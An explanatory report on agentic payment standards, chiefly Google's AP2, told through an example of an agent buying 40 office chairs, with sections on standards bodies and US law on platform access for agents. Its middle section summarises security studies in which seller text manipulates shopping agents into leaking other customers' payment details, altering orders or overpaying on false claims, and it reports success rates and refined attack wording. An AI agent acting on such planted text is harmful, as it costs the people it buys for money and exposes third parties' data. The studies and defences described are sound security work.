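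A purchase requires several standards, because different protocols handle finding chairs, placing an order, proving that the firm allowed it and moving the money. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) describes these protocols as a stack rather than rivals in one standards war, and warns merchants against waiting for a single winner.

### The main protocols and their jobs

| Job | Standard | What it does | Who is behind it | Version or launch |
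|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting agents to tools | Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Gives agents a common way to use other software and data | Anthropic created it; the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, now runs it | Version 2026-07-28 |
| Agents talking to agents | Agent2Agent (A2A) | Lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks | Google created it and gave it to the Linux Foundation | Launched April 2025 |
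| Shopping and checkout | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Lets agents buy from different retailers without custom work for each | Google | Launched January 2026 |
| Shopping and checkout | Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Lets an agent such as ChatGPT complete a seller's checkout | OpenAI and Stripe | Launched September 2025 |
| Proof of authority | AP2 | Carries signed mandates that state what an agent may buy and pay | Google created it; the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, now develops it | Version 0.2, April 2026 |
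| Proof of authority | Verifiable Intent | Provides signed evidence that a purchase stayed within what the user approved | Mastercard, with Google; also now at the FIDO Alliance | Draft 0.1, 2026 |
| Proof of authority | Trusted Agent Protocol | Signs an agent's web requests so that sellers can distinguish it from a malicious bot | Visa | Launched October 2025 |
| Moving money | Card networks | Carry payments from the buyer's bank to the seller's | Visa, Mastercard and others | Each network has its own rules |
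| Moving money | x402 | Lets a website request payment, usually in digital currency, as part of an ordinary web exchange | Coinbase | Launched May 2025 |

For the chair order, the agent might use MCP to read the firm's list of approved sellers, UCP to fill a basket at seller A, AP2 to prove that the firm allowed the purchase, and a card network to pay.

Some of these protocols compete. UCP supports purchases inside Google's AI products, so a seller that wants orders from both Gemini and ChatGPT may have to support both UCP and ACP. MCP may also expand into messaging for agents and agent identity, which *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists among its priorities, although A2A and the proof-of-authority standards already cover much of this.

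### The five roles in AP2

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles.

| Role | Who might fill it | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The chair agent | Finds the chairs, assembles the order and presents the mandates |
| Trusted surface | An approval screen in the office manager's wallet app | Shows the terms to the manager and obtains a signature |
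| Credential provider | The digital wallet that holds the firm's card | Checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token |
| Merchant | Seller A | Signs the terms of the order, checks the checkout mandate and delivers the chairs |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that handles seller A's card payments | Checks that the token is for this order and takes the payment |

One company can fill several roles. For example, the agent's provider could also run the approval screen and the wallet.

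AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker, including the firm's own. It therefore requires that the trusted surface not use a language model and that every check run in ordinary code, even at a company that otherwise uses AI agents.

### What the office manager signs on Monday

The manager will be away when the agent finds the chairs, so the agent drafts two mandates in advance. AP2 calls these "open" because they set limits for an order that doesn't exist yet. The manager reads them on the trusted surface and confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface then signs them.

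| | Open checkout mandate | Open payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 40 chairs from a list of acceptable products | Not included |
| Seller | Any on the approved list | Any on the approved list |
| Amount | Not included | At most $6,000 |
| Means of payment | Not included | The firm's card |
| Agent | The chair agent's public key | The chair agent's public key |
| Expiry | Friday 17:00 | Friday 17:00 |
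| Link | None | Hash of the open checkout mandate |

The mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the matching private key. The hash stops anyone from using the $6,000 payment mandate to buy anything but the chairs.

The list of goods is much narrower than Monday's instruction to "buy 40 office chairs". AP2 identifies each acceptable product by an ID, often the seller's stock code, so the agent has to find suitable models at the approved sellers before the manager signs. If it finds a better chair on Tuesday, it needs a new mandate.

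Developers can add other constraints, such as a product category. But a system that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, because ignoring it could allow a purchase that the user had forbidden. *Verifiable Intent*, an independent draft (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), proposes a new family of constraints. Until sellers and wallets adopt them, any AP2 mandate that uses one will fail that check, and the order may go back to a person.

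### From offer to receipt on Wednesday

On Wednesday the agent settles on 40 chairs from seller A for $5,900. The purchase then goes through six steps:

1. Seller A's system returns a signed checkout, which lists the goods and the total price. The signature commits the seller to those terms.
2. The agent's software creates two "closed" mandates for this particular order and signs them with the agent's private key. The checkout mandate contains the seller's signed checkout. The payment mandate names the seller, the card and the amount of $5,900. Both include a hash of the signed checkout, and each also includes a hash that ties it to its open mandate.
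3. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet. The wallet checks the signatures and confirms that the amount, seller and card are within the manager's limits. It then releases a payment token for this order.
4. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to seller A. The seller confirms that the hash matches its latest checkout, that its name is on the approved list and that the goods are acceptable.
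5. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment.
6. The processor signs a payment receipt for the agent, the wallet and, where relevant, the card network. The seller signs a checkout receipt for the agent. Each receipt includes the hash of the mandate it answers.

Using two mandates helps the firm keep its $6,000 ceiling secret, because the seller's copy omits that figure. The agent also reveals only seller A's entry on the approved list and leaves the others as hashes. The wallet app can add decoy hashes to hide how many sellers the firm has approved.

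A seller may still learn the buying firm's spending limit after the price is settled. In AP2's example flow, the payment processor receives the payment mandates inside the token, and a seller may act as its own processor. Seller A cannot raise a price it has already signed, but it could use the limit when pricing the firm's next order.

### An order that passes and one that fails

Suppose the agent had chosen an approved seller C, whose 40 chairs cost $6,200.

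| Check | Who makes it | Seller A, $5,900 | Seller C, $6,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved seller | Wallet and seller | Pass | Pass |
| 40 acceptable chairs | Seller | Pass | Pass |
| Mandates still valid | Wallet and seller | Pass | Pass |
| At most $6,000 | Wallet | Pass | Fail |

The wallet would refuse to release a token and would send the agent a signed receipt with an error code. The agent's own software should catch the problem before signing, but the wallet's check works even if an attacker has taken over the agent. Once the agent receives the rejection, it can use the same open mandate for a cheaper order.

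The goods must match the mandate exactly, so an order for 38 chairs fails, as does an order for 40 chairs and a footrest. The agent also cannot buy 20 chairs from each of two sellers, because v0.2 does not support splitting a checkout mandate across orders. AP2's documentation says a future extension could allow this but would have to prevent duplicate orders.

Both sides must also read a standard the same way, and v0.2 is unclear in places. The amount limit should be a whole number of cents, so $6,000 is written as 600,000. But the example next to that rule has a limit of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the firm's software wrote 6000.00 and the wallet read it as cents, the limit would be $60. A wallet that read 600,000 as dollars would approve an order a hundred times too large.

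Mixed orders raise a similar problem. Suppose the manager accepts either a black or a grey chair, and the agent orders 25 black and 15 grey. The order would pass the rule for checking goods, since the matching items add up to 40. But a definition elsewhere in the documentation requires "one and only one" of the acceptable items to be present, so another seller's system might refuse the order.

### When the manager approves the final order

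AP2 also covers purchases with the user present. The agent assembles the order and seller A signs the checkout as before. The manager then sees 40 chairs, seller A and $5,900 on the trusted surface, and signs the closed mandates directly. This approval uses neither open mandates nor the agent's key. The wallet and the seller verify the signature on the final terms and have no constraints to check.

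This lets the manager notice problems the limits didn't cover, such as a flimsy frame or a no-returns policy, but the agent has to wait for the manager. According to AP2's specification, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job.

The protocol therefore adds most when the user is absent. The FIDO Alliance describes this mode as a key addition in v0.2. If the seller's system cannot evaluate one of the constraints, it can switch modes partway through by returning an error that brings the manager back to approve the final order.

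### Whose signature the seller trusts

The signature on Monday's mandates may not come from the manager's own key. AP2 allows two arrangements.

In one arrangement, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the manager a credential, and the wallet app signs with its key. A seller that trusts the bank can accept mandates from any agent the manager uses, without knowing the agent's provider.

In the other, the provider shows the manager the terms on its trusted surface and signs with its own key. Nobody has to issue a credential beforehand, but every seller has to decide which providers it trusts. That brings back part of the problem of pairwise arrangements and probably favours large providers that sellers already know.

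The provider's signature is also weaker evidence, because it shows only that the provider vouches for the manager's consent, much as a "Confirm" entry in a provider's log does. A provider that earns a commission on the chairs would profit from the purchase it vouches for. AP2 requires the provider to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, which protects against a hijacked agent but not against a dishonest provider.

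### What AP2 leaves out

AP2 v0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If a shopping agent hands the payment to a second agent, AP2 has no standard way to give that second agent a narrower mandate. OAuth drafts describe how to narrow a token, but AP2 does not require sellers to accept a narrowed token.

AP2 sets out how to verify the evidence in a dispute. The investigator recalculates the hash of seller A's signed checkout, checks it against both mandates and matches each receipt to its mandate. These checks can establish what the manager approved and what the seller offered. The specification does not specify who hears the dispute or how long the firm has to raise it, and it leaves liability to the payment networks.

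AP2 sets no retention period. If a firm's chairs start breaking after eight months, it may need the signed checkout to show which model it ordered. Either the agent or the seller could supply the checkout mandate, but both may have deleted it by then. AP2's specification says that an automatic way to retrieve the mandate would be very useful, but leaves the details for later.

Cancellation has the same gap. AP2's documentation recommends that providers let users manage their active mandates, but it defines no message for telling seller A that the manager has withdrawn one. The firm would have to rely on its provider to stop the agent, or on the wallet to refuse payment.

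Whether a seller must deal with an agent depends on the law and the seller's own terms, not on whether they share a protocol.

### Keeping a running total

To prevent the 80-chair problem, AP2 requires that an agent that has presented an open mandate not use it for another order until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. This rule depends on the provider's software. Two copies of the agent that shared a key but not their records could each sign an order for $5,900, and the two sellers would have no way to detect the overlap. The wallet could detect it, because it would receive both requests, but under AP2 wallets and networks "may" reject overlapping mandates and are not required to.

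Repeat purchases need a running total as well. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. Its first three purchases might stay within the limit and the fourth take the total over it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 has a budget constraint, but whoever checks it must add up the earlier payments. A wallet can add up its own payments, but not those made through another wallet.

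EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has proposed a shared record of what a consumer has authorised (EMVCo, 2026). Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* lists its owners as American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. EMVCo's draft framework of 1 September 2026 describes "Intent Services", where payment companies could register the consumer's authorisation, then look it up and update it before, during and after a purchase.

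Of these standards, this comes closest to a register of objectives, although it would mainly record permissions. Thieves would also find it as tempting as a sealed register. EMVCo accepted comments on the framework until 30 September, and adoption is voluntary.

### Who writes the standards

The FIDO Alliance is best known for passkeys, which let people log in without a password. On 28 April 2026, it announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Its Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will review both and develop specifications from them. A new working group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, will address how agents prove who they act for.

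Verifiable Intent is a chain of up to three signed layers, as Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes:

- A bank or wallet gives the user a credential that lasts about a year and names the key on the user's device.
- The user's device signs the limits for the agent, which stay valid for between 24 hours and 30 days.
- The agent signs the final payment details for the card network and the final order for the seller. These last about five minutes.

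The chair order would fit this scheme because its authority runs from Monday to Friday. If the manager approved the final order in person, the chain would stop at the second layer and the approval would last about 15 minutes.

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how to create and share a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent defines how to prove it. In practice the two overlap, because in both the user signs limits, the agent signs a final order and a final payment, and a hash links the order to the payment. They can also differ in how they handle product details, as AP2 checks the product's ID, while Verifiable Intent treats brand, colour and size as information that no system enforces.

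NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. That month it also published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the conference session announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has used the responses to shape a planned project that will demonstrate identification, authentication and authorisation for agents. The demonstration could help firms choose between designs, but they would not be required to follow it.

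The IETF supplies some of the parts that AP2 uses. AP2's mandates rely on a format, published by the IETF as a finished specification, that lets the holder of a signed document reveal some entries and hide the rest. *SD-JWT VC* (Terbu et al., 2026), which sets out the rules for using that format in credentials, was still a working-group draft in April. The method for chaining an agent's signature to a user's comes from one person's draft, yet AP2 treats it as a required reference.

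*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft with staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among its authors, would save the seller from setting up each agent by hand. The seller's authorisation server could trust an agent platform once and then issue tokens to new agents it has never seen. However, the draft covers agents that act on their own behalf but not those acting for a user, so it would not prove that the firm had approved the chairs. Unlike the AIMS draft, it has no formal standing at the IETF.

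### Too many standards, or one too early?

Small sellers have the most to lose from competing standards. A large retailer can pay engineers to support UCP, ACP and several ways of proving authority, but a furniture shop with three employees may support only one protocol and lose orders from agents that use another. Kaushik also warns that protocols will represent consent differently. If a $6,000 limit included tax in one protocol and excluded it in another, a firm that used both would have two limits without knowing it.

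Translating between protocols could reduce the cost. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make theirs compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). But a translator can carry over only the limits that both protocols support. If AP2's list of acceptable chairs had no equivalent in the other protocol, the translator would have to refuse the order or drop the list, and dropping it could let the agent buy 40 stools instead.

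Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, argues for agreeing on standards early in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). His example is the US card industry, which kept insecure magnetic stripes for years after other countries had adopted chips. Shikiar has an obvious interest in promoting standards, and his example also supports the case against early agreement. The magnetic stripe was itself a successful shared standard, and replacing it was slow and expensive once millions of shops had machines that read it.

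Agent protocols are changing fast enough that requiring one design by law is a real risk. The two main developer kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had each passed a billion downloads when its maintainers replaced the core design in July 2026. MCP had kept a connection's state from one message to the next, and now works through separate requests and responses (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026). Developers had been asking for the change, but a law requiring the old design would have made it much harder. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) has since announced a schedule of two releases a year, which should give developers more time to prepare.

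The first version of AP2 had separate mandates for intent, cart and payment, while v0.2 has two types that can each be open or closed. Systems must match a mandate's version label exactly, so a seller that supports only an older format has to refuse a newer one. Refusing is safer than guessing how to interpret the mandate, but an agent may have to support several formats for years.

Lock-in can also favour particular companies. Moving AP2 to an industry body reduces Google's control over it, but Nawrocki (2026) observes in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field. The companies that contributed the first drafts hold several of the leading posts in the groups that will revise them, while small merchants and consumer groups hold none.

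Making AP2 v0.2 compulsory now would therefore be premature, because it would lock in the gaps in delegation, cancellation and record retention along with the parts that work. Agreeing on definitions for a few common limits (price, quantity, seller and expiry) is more urgent and less risky. These limits will matter under any protocol, and companies could define them precisely while still competing on everything else.

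They could also share a set of test orders that every system must accept or refuse, such as the $5,900 and $6,200 purchases. The FIDO Alliance already certifies products that follow its specifications, so it could run these tests. A wallet that mistook cents for dollars would fail the $6,200 test.

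## Do signed authorisations keep an agent within its principal's wishes?

Signed authorisations alone don't keep an agent within its principal's wishes. When the chair order reaches the firm's wallet, valid signatures show that the firm authorised an order of this kind and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent chose the chairs the firm would have wanted. Suppose two approved sellers offer equally good chairs, seller A for $5,900 and seller B for $4,800, and misleading text on seller A's product page leads the agent to pay $5,900. The manager's limit is $6,000, so the order passes every check in AP2, and an auditor who compared it with the signed mandates would find nothing wrong.

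Three security studies of AP2, all from 2026, examine how this can happen.

### A first test with basketball shoes

In January, for *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a working shopping agent on the first version of the protocol. This agent and three others, acting as the seller, the wallet and the payment processor, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every trial used the same request for outdoor basketball shoes.

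The agent ranked products sensibly when their descriptions were ordinary. When the researchers hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted. In ten further trials, a dishonest user tried to persuade the agent to reveal another customer's data. The agent revealed the data in two trials and made partial attempts to do so in three more.

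These trials show that manipulation is possible, but not how common it would be. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. A high ranking also does not guarantee a purchase, and Debi and colleagues tested no defences.

### Forty-eight threats

In August 2026, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues published *Beyond the Mandate*, a much broader analysis of AP2 v0.2. They followed a purchase from the creation of the signing keys to the storage of receipts, under five arrangements of agents and tools, including a marketplace that acts for many sellers. They found 48 threats.

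To rank the threats, they averaged two scores out of 10, one for the severity of the flaw and one for how much features such as the agent's autonomy and memory make it worse. They multiplied the average by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations, not real incidents. Misleading material that reaches the agent before anyone signs, the threat closest to the chair example, scored 8.3 and 6.5:

(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

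Eight threats scored high (7.0 or more) in at least one arrangement. The scores assume no added defences and do not estimate how often an attack would occur. One person assigned them, but eight outside raters, who each assessed 15 threats, chose the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings.

One demonstration shows how a spending limit can be set too high before anyone signs it. A user asks for a camera costing at most $50. The seller's terms and quotes lead the agent to draft a mandate with a limit of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money. A second agent should object but doesn't, because an update has loosened its instructions. The user assumes the extra room is harmless and approves the mandate. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, which is within the signed limit.

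Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen show the exact maximum, point out any missing restriction on the payee, and block the signing of any limit above the user's own. To make that last check, the screen needs to get the user's limit from a source other than the agent. The office manager could enter $6,000 directly on the approval screen.

Some of the eight high-rated threats do not concern what the user wanted. In one, a wallet that serves several merchants gives one of them a payment credential belonging to a rival's customer. In another, the shopping agent writes the fraud-risk information that the wallet relies on, although AP2's *Payment Mandate* describes the approval screen as collecting it.

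### Three kinds of manipulation

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, September 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. The researchers ran Google's unmodified sample code for AP2 v0.2 and gave a dishonest seller control of the product text. They tested three kinds of manipulation on the line of small Gemini models that the sample agents use by default.

| Manipulation | What the seller's text gets the agent to do | Success rate | Model |
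|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Look up another customer's payment details | 90% of 50 trials | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default |
| Order | Change the order, for example by adding an item or raising a price | 56% of 50 trials | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Choice | Prefer a more expensive product because of a false factual claim | 73.3% of 90 trials | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, its successor |

The older default model fell for the choice manipulation only 23.3% of the time, so moving to its successor would make this problem worse.

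The first two rates measure what a persistent attacker can achieve. Louck and colleagues refined their wording over three rounds, and the rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the credential manipulation and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the order manipulation. A dishonest seller could probably afford to do the same, since running the 1,440 core scenarios on eight models cost the researchers $7.35.

Unlike ordinary prompt injection, the choice manipulation contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in web pages does not address it. It is closer to false advertising, and a human buyer might believe the claim too. Louck and colleagues did not test people, so their results do not show whether agents are easier to fool than people.

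The researchers tested the choice manipulation on many other models. Across seventeen Google models, it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, and more capable models were not reliably safer. It succeeded 67.1% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 61.9%, corrected from an early result of zero that occurred because a length limit had cut off the model's replies before they named a product.

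Of two models from other vendors, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell for it 41.1% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 1.2%. Opus 5 declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, checked availability with the seller or suggested another product. Its low rate suggests developers can train models to resist. In a separate credential test with 20 trials per model, one Google model leaked data 5% of the time and another 95%, so a firm cannot infer resistance from the vendor's name. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 already have successors, so their figures will soon be out of date.

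How the text reaches the agent also matters. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest false claim in all eight trials when a user pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when it read the claim on a web page. A purchasing agent gets most of its product information from web pages.

### What the tests leave open

None of the studies tested a live payment service. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, and Google's public code covered only part of the protocol, so they built their own testbed. They could not show whether other companies' systems will have the same flaws, or whether checks by banks and card networks would stop the payments.

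Google's sample code contains two shopping agents. Louck and colleagues tested the one for purchases with the user present, which leaves the constraint fields empty. The other, for purchases with the user absent, fills in a list of permitted payees and an amount range, but they have not yet tested it end to end against the choice manipulation. The success rates therefore come from an agent without the limits that AP2 relies on when the user is absent.

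A manager who approves the final order would notice if it were for 400 chairs, but the approval screen would not show that the agent had passed over equally good chairs priced at $4,800.

The protocol's vendor accepted the credential leak as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it, but the sample code still had the flaw when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper. The vendor was still reviewing their findings on the choice manipulation.

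### AP2's answer is to limit the damage

AP2 assumes that attackers can manipulate agents, so it relies on constraints to keep the worst-case impact of poor purchase decisions "strictly bounded" (*Security and Privacy Considerations*).

Louck and colleagues checked how far such limits reach by applying them to manipulated orders from 27 models:

- A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 redirected payments.
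- A ceiling at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated prices, where $349 had become $401.35.
- The same ceiling stopped none of the 597 orders with an added item, because the total had not changed.

Checking the order against the list of goods in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* should reveal added items. But the seller makes that check, and a seller that had manipulated the order could skip it. The firm could later use the seller's signed checkout to prove what happened, but it would already have paid.

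Constraints also cannot prevent the credential manipulation. In the sample code, the agent looks up payment methods before an order exists, so there is no mandate to compare the request with.

### How binding checks work

Louck and colleagues propose what they call binding checks, in which ordinary code compares each step of a purchase with something already on record.

To stop the credential manipulation, the wallet no longer lets the agent specify whose payment details it wants. The agent supplies only a session number, and the wallet looks up who logged in to that session and issues a single-use token for one order and one seller. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the wallet could also stop the leak more simply, by refusing any request about an account other than the one logged in. The 90% success rate therefore reflects the lack of this check as much as the agent's susceptibility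 to manipulation.

To stop the order manipulation, software saves each product's identity, price and currency when the agent sees the listing. It later accepts the signed order only if:

- every item matches a saved product and price
- the quantity is no more than the user requested
- the currency matches and the total equals the sum of the lines
- the money goes to the seller that displayed the product.

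Together with checks for reused or overlong mandates, these rules rejected all seven types of altered order in the study.

The checks avoid false positives because they compare numbers and identities instead of judging whether a text is suspicious. The researchers' own text scanner did much worse. It wrongly blocked 12% of harmless samples in a stress test, and AI models got 79% of the order manipulations past it by rewording them.

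The claim of zero false positives rests more on this logic than on experience with real shops. In the main test, the checks accepted all 68 orders that matched their listings. But an order would fail the checks if the shop added a delivery charge that it hadn't displayed, or changed the price after the agent saw the listing. Refusing such an order is arguably right, but the firm would still not have the chairs it needs.

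Those 68 orders were successful choice manipulations. Each contained a real product at its displayed price, so the binding checks found no discrepancy. The only visible sign was that the user was paying more than necessary.

Louck and colleagues therefore add a spending rule. Software finds the cheapest product that meets the request. If the agent chose a more expensive one and the user set no budget, the software asks the user to confirm. The rule flagged all 68 manipulated orders. It also flagged all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product that came without a budget, but none of the eight that included a budget.

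I think a budget is a weaker safeguard than the paper suggests. The rule treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount, so with the firm's $6,000 limit, the manager would not be asked to confirm the $5,900 order and it would go through. Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget leaves the protection intact, but this can be true only if the budget is close to the cheapest suitable price. The rule also misses a bad product promoted at the lowest price, and it depends on the manager reading the question before clicking "yes".

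### What a tight scope saves on the chairs

Suppose that both sellers' chairs are on the list of acceptable products in Monday's mandates. The limits stop some losses and permit others:

| What goes wrong | Do Monday's limits stop it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The payment goes to an unapproved seller | Yes, the wallet refuses | |
| Seller A raises its price to $6,200 | Yes, the wallet refuses | |
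| Seller B lists the chairs at $4,800 but charges $5,900 | No | Comparing the order with the listing |
| Seller A adds footrests within the $6,000 | Only if seller A makes its own check | Comparing the order with the listing |
| A false claim moves the agent from seller B to seller A | No | A lower ceiling, or the manager's confirmation |
| The chairs match the list but soon break | No | A better list |
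| The agent drafts a higher ceiling and the manager signs it | No | An approval screen that knows the firm's own limit |

On an order for suitable chairs, the firm can overpay by at most the difference between its ceiling and the best available price. With a ceiling of $6,000 and a best price of $4,800, that is $1,200. A ceiling of $5,000 would cut it to $200.

With the lower ceiling, the agent must ask the manager before buying seller A's chairs, even if seller B really has sold out. But asking gives the manager a chance to contact seller B, which would expose a false claim about seller B's stock.

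The manager may not know on Monday that good chairs cost $4,800. The agent could first collect quotes without authority to buy, and the manager could then set the ceiling just above the best one. Someone might have manipulated the agent by then, so the approval screen should show the sellers' signed quotes, not the agent's summary.

The manager could go further and approve only seller B's chairs. The wallet would then block any payment to seller A, whatever appeared on its product page. But the manager would have chosen the seller, and the agent would only be placing the order. A firm that wants the agent to use its judgement has to accept some risk of bad judgement. For 40 chairs, the manager may reasonably accept a possible loss of $1,200 to avoid comparing sellers. For 4,000 chairs at the same prices, the possible loss would be $120,000, and it would be worth spending an afternoon reading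 quotes.

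## Must platforms admit other firms' agents?

Current US law generally doesn't require platforms to admit other firms' agents. A marketplace can turn away every outside agent, even if both sides support the same protocol. Suppose the chairs cost $4,800 on a marketplace that refuses outside agents, and the cheapest equally good ones elsewhere cost $5,900. Even if the firm's agent presents a valid AP2 mandate, the marketplace doesn't have to read it, and the refusal costs the firm $1,100.

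Refusing agents can also make them less safe. A refused agent might still get in by using the office manager's password and clicking through the site as a person would. The marketplace would then receive no mandate, so it could not check its spending limit or deadline.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In the leading US case, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start purchases. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. An earlier ruling seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in 2016 that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have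 willingly shared their passwords. A district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that ban on 4 August 2026 because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win under either law (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to a passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026). Because the assistant works this way, the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal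 charges (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

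The ruling gives agents only limited protection. It covers only "access" under the anti-hacking laws, and the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort. It may not help an agent that contacts the shop from its provider's servers, since The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* notes that in this case the user's own browser communicated with Amazon. A footnote in the ruling also preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

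That footnote could move the legal risk from the provider to the customer. If a marketplace's terms ban outside agents and the office manager sends one anyway, the firm may have broken the contract. Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's article, worries that people would have to check whether they are allowed to visit every site they use. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against the maker of software for buying scarce tickets. Amazon could therefore still succeed with other claims.

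### What the AI AGENT Act would require

The AI AGENT Act would give users a right to send agents to the largest platforms. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a discussion draft on 29 June, and Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor, and the last recorded step is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. An earlier Warner bill on switching between online services, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025), had a Republican co-sponsor, Josh Hawley.

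According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced bill has four main parts: a right to delegate, access duties for platforms, duties for agents, and registration of providers. The U.S. Senate's June draft sets out the same four parts in detail.

The draft covers consumer-facing services, including shopping, social media, personal finance and AI, that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. Amazon and the largest banks would probably be covered, but a furniture shop would not. Even on Amazon, the firm might not benefit, because the draft gives the right to "each end user" under a heading about individuals and does not mention business accounts.

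A consumer's agent would gain access like this:

1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC may let providers vouch for themselves at this stage, but it or a certification body must evaluate each registration within 180 days.
2. The user authorises the agent, in a form that the platform can verify.
3. The agent enters through an interface that the platform must maintain on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. It can do what the user could do there, and no more.
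4. If the platform connects its own agent, it must offer competing agents a functionally equivalent interface.

The draft counts anyone who runs an agent for their own use as a provider. A hobbyist running OpenClaw would therefore have to register with a federal agency before the agent could use one of these interfaces.

Certification bodies would publish standards for agents and reassess them periodically. The FTC would presume that a certified agent complies with the law unless someone showed otherwise. To keep these bodies independent, the draft excludes any that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. But a body that got a third of its revenue from each of three large providers would still qualify.

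The bill would not directly settle the dispute over Comet. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address agents that control a user's browser. Under the bill, agents would instead use a separate access route and identify themselves, so the platform could apply security rules to them and cut them off without locking out the user. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, though, a provider may prefer to use the browser, where it doesn't have to register.

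### When a platform could refuse an agent

The U.S. Senate draft lets a platform refuse an agent if:

- its provider has not registered
- the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity
- the customer has withdrawn consent
- the agent fails the platform's privacy or security standards.

The last ground is the broadest, because platforms write those standards themselves. The standards may go only as far as reasonably necessary to address a threat, and the FTC would publish them. A platform that used them to refuse an agent would have to explain why to the FTC and the provider. The provider would then have 14 days to fix the problem, a provisional figure that is bracketed in the draft. The provider could also appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or lacked support.

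The platform may keep the agent out during those 14 days, and the draft sets no deadline for deciding an appeal. An agent refused on Monday could therefore still be shut out well after the firm's Friday deadline, even if the FTC later found that the platform had no good reason to refuse it. A large provider could wait, but a start-up whose agent didn't work on Amazon for a month might lose many of its customers.

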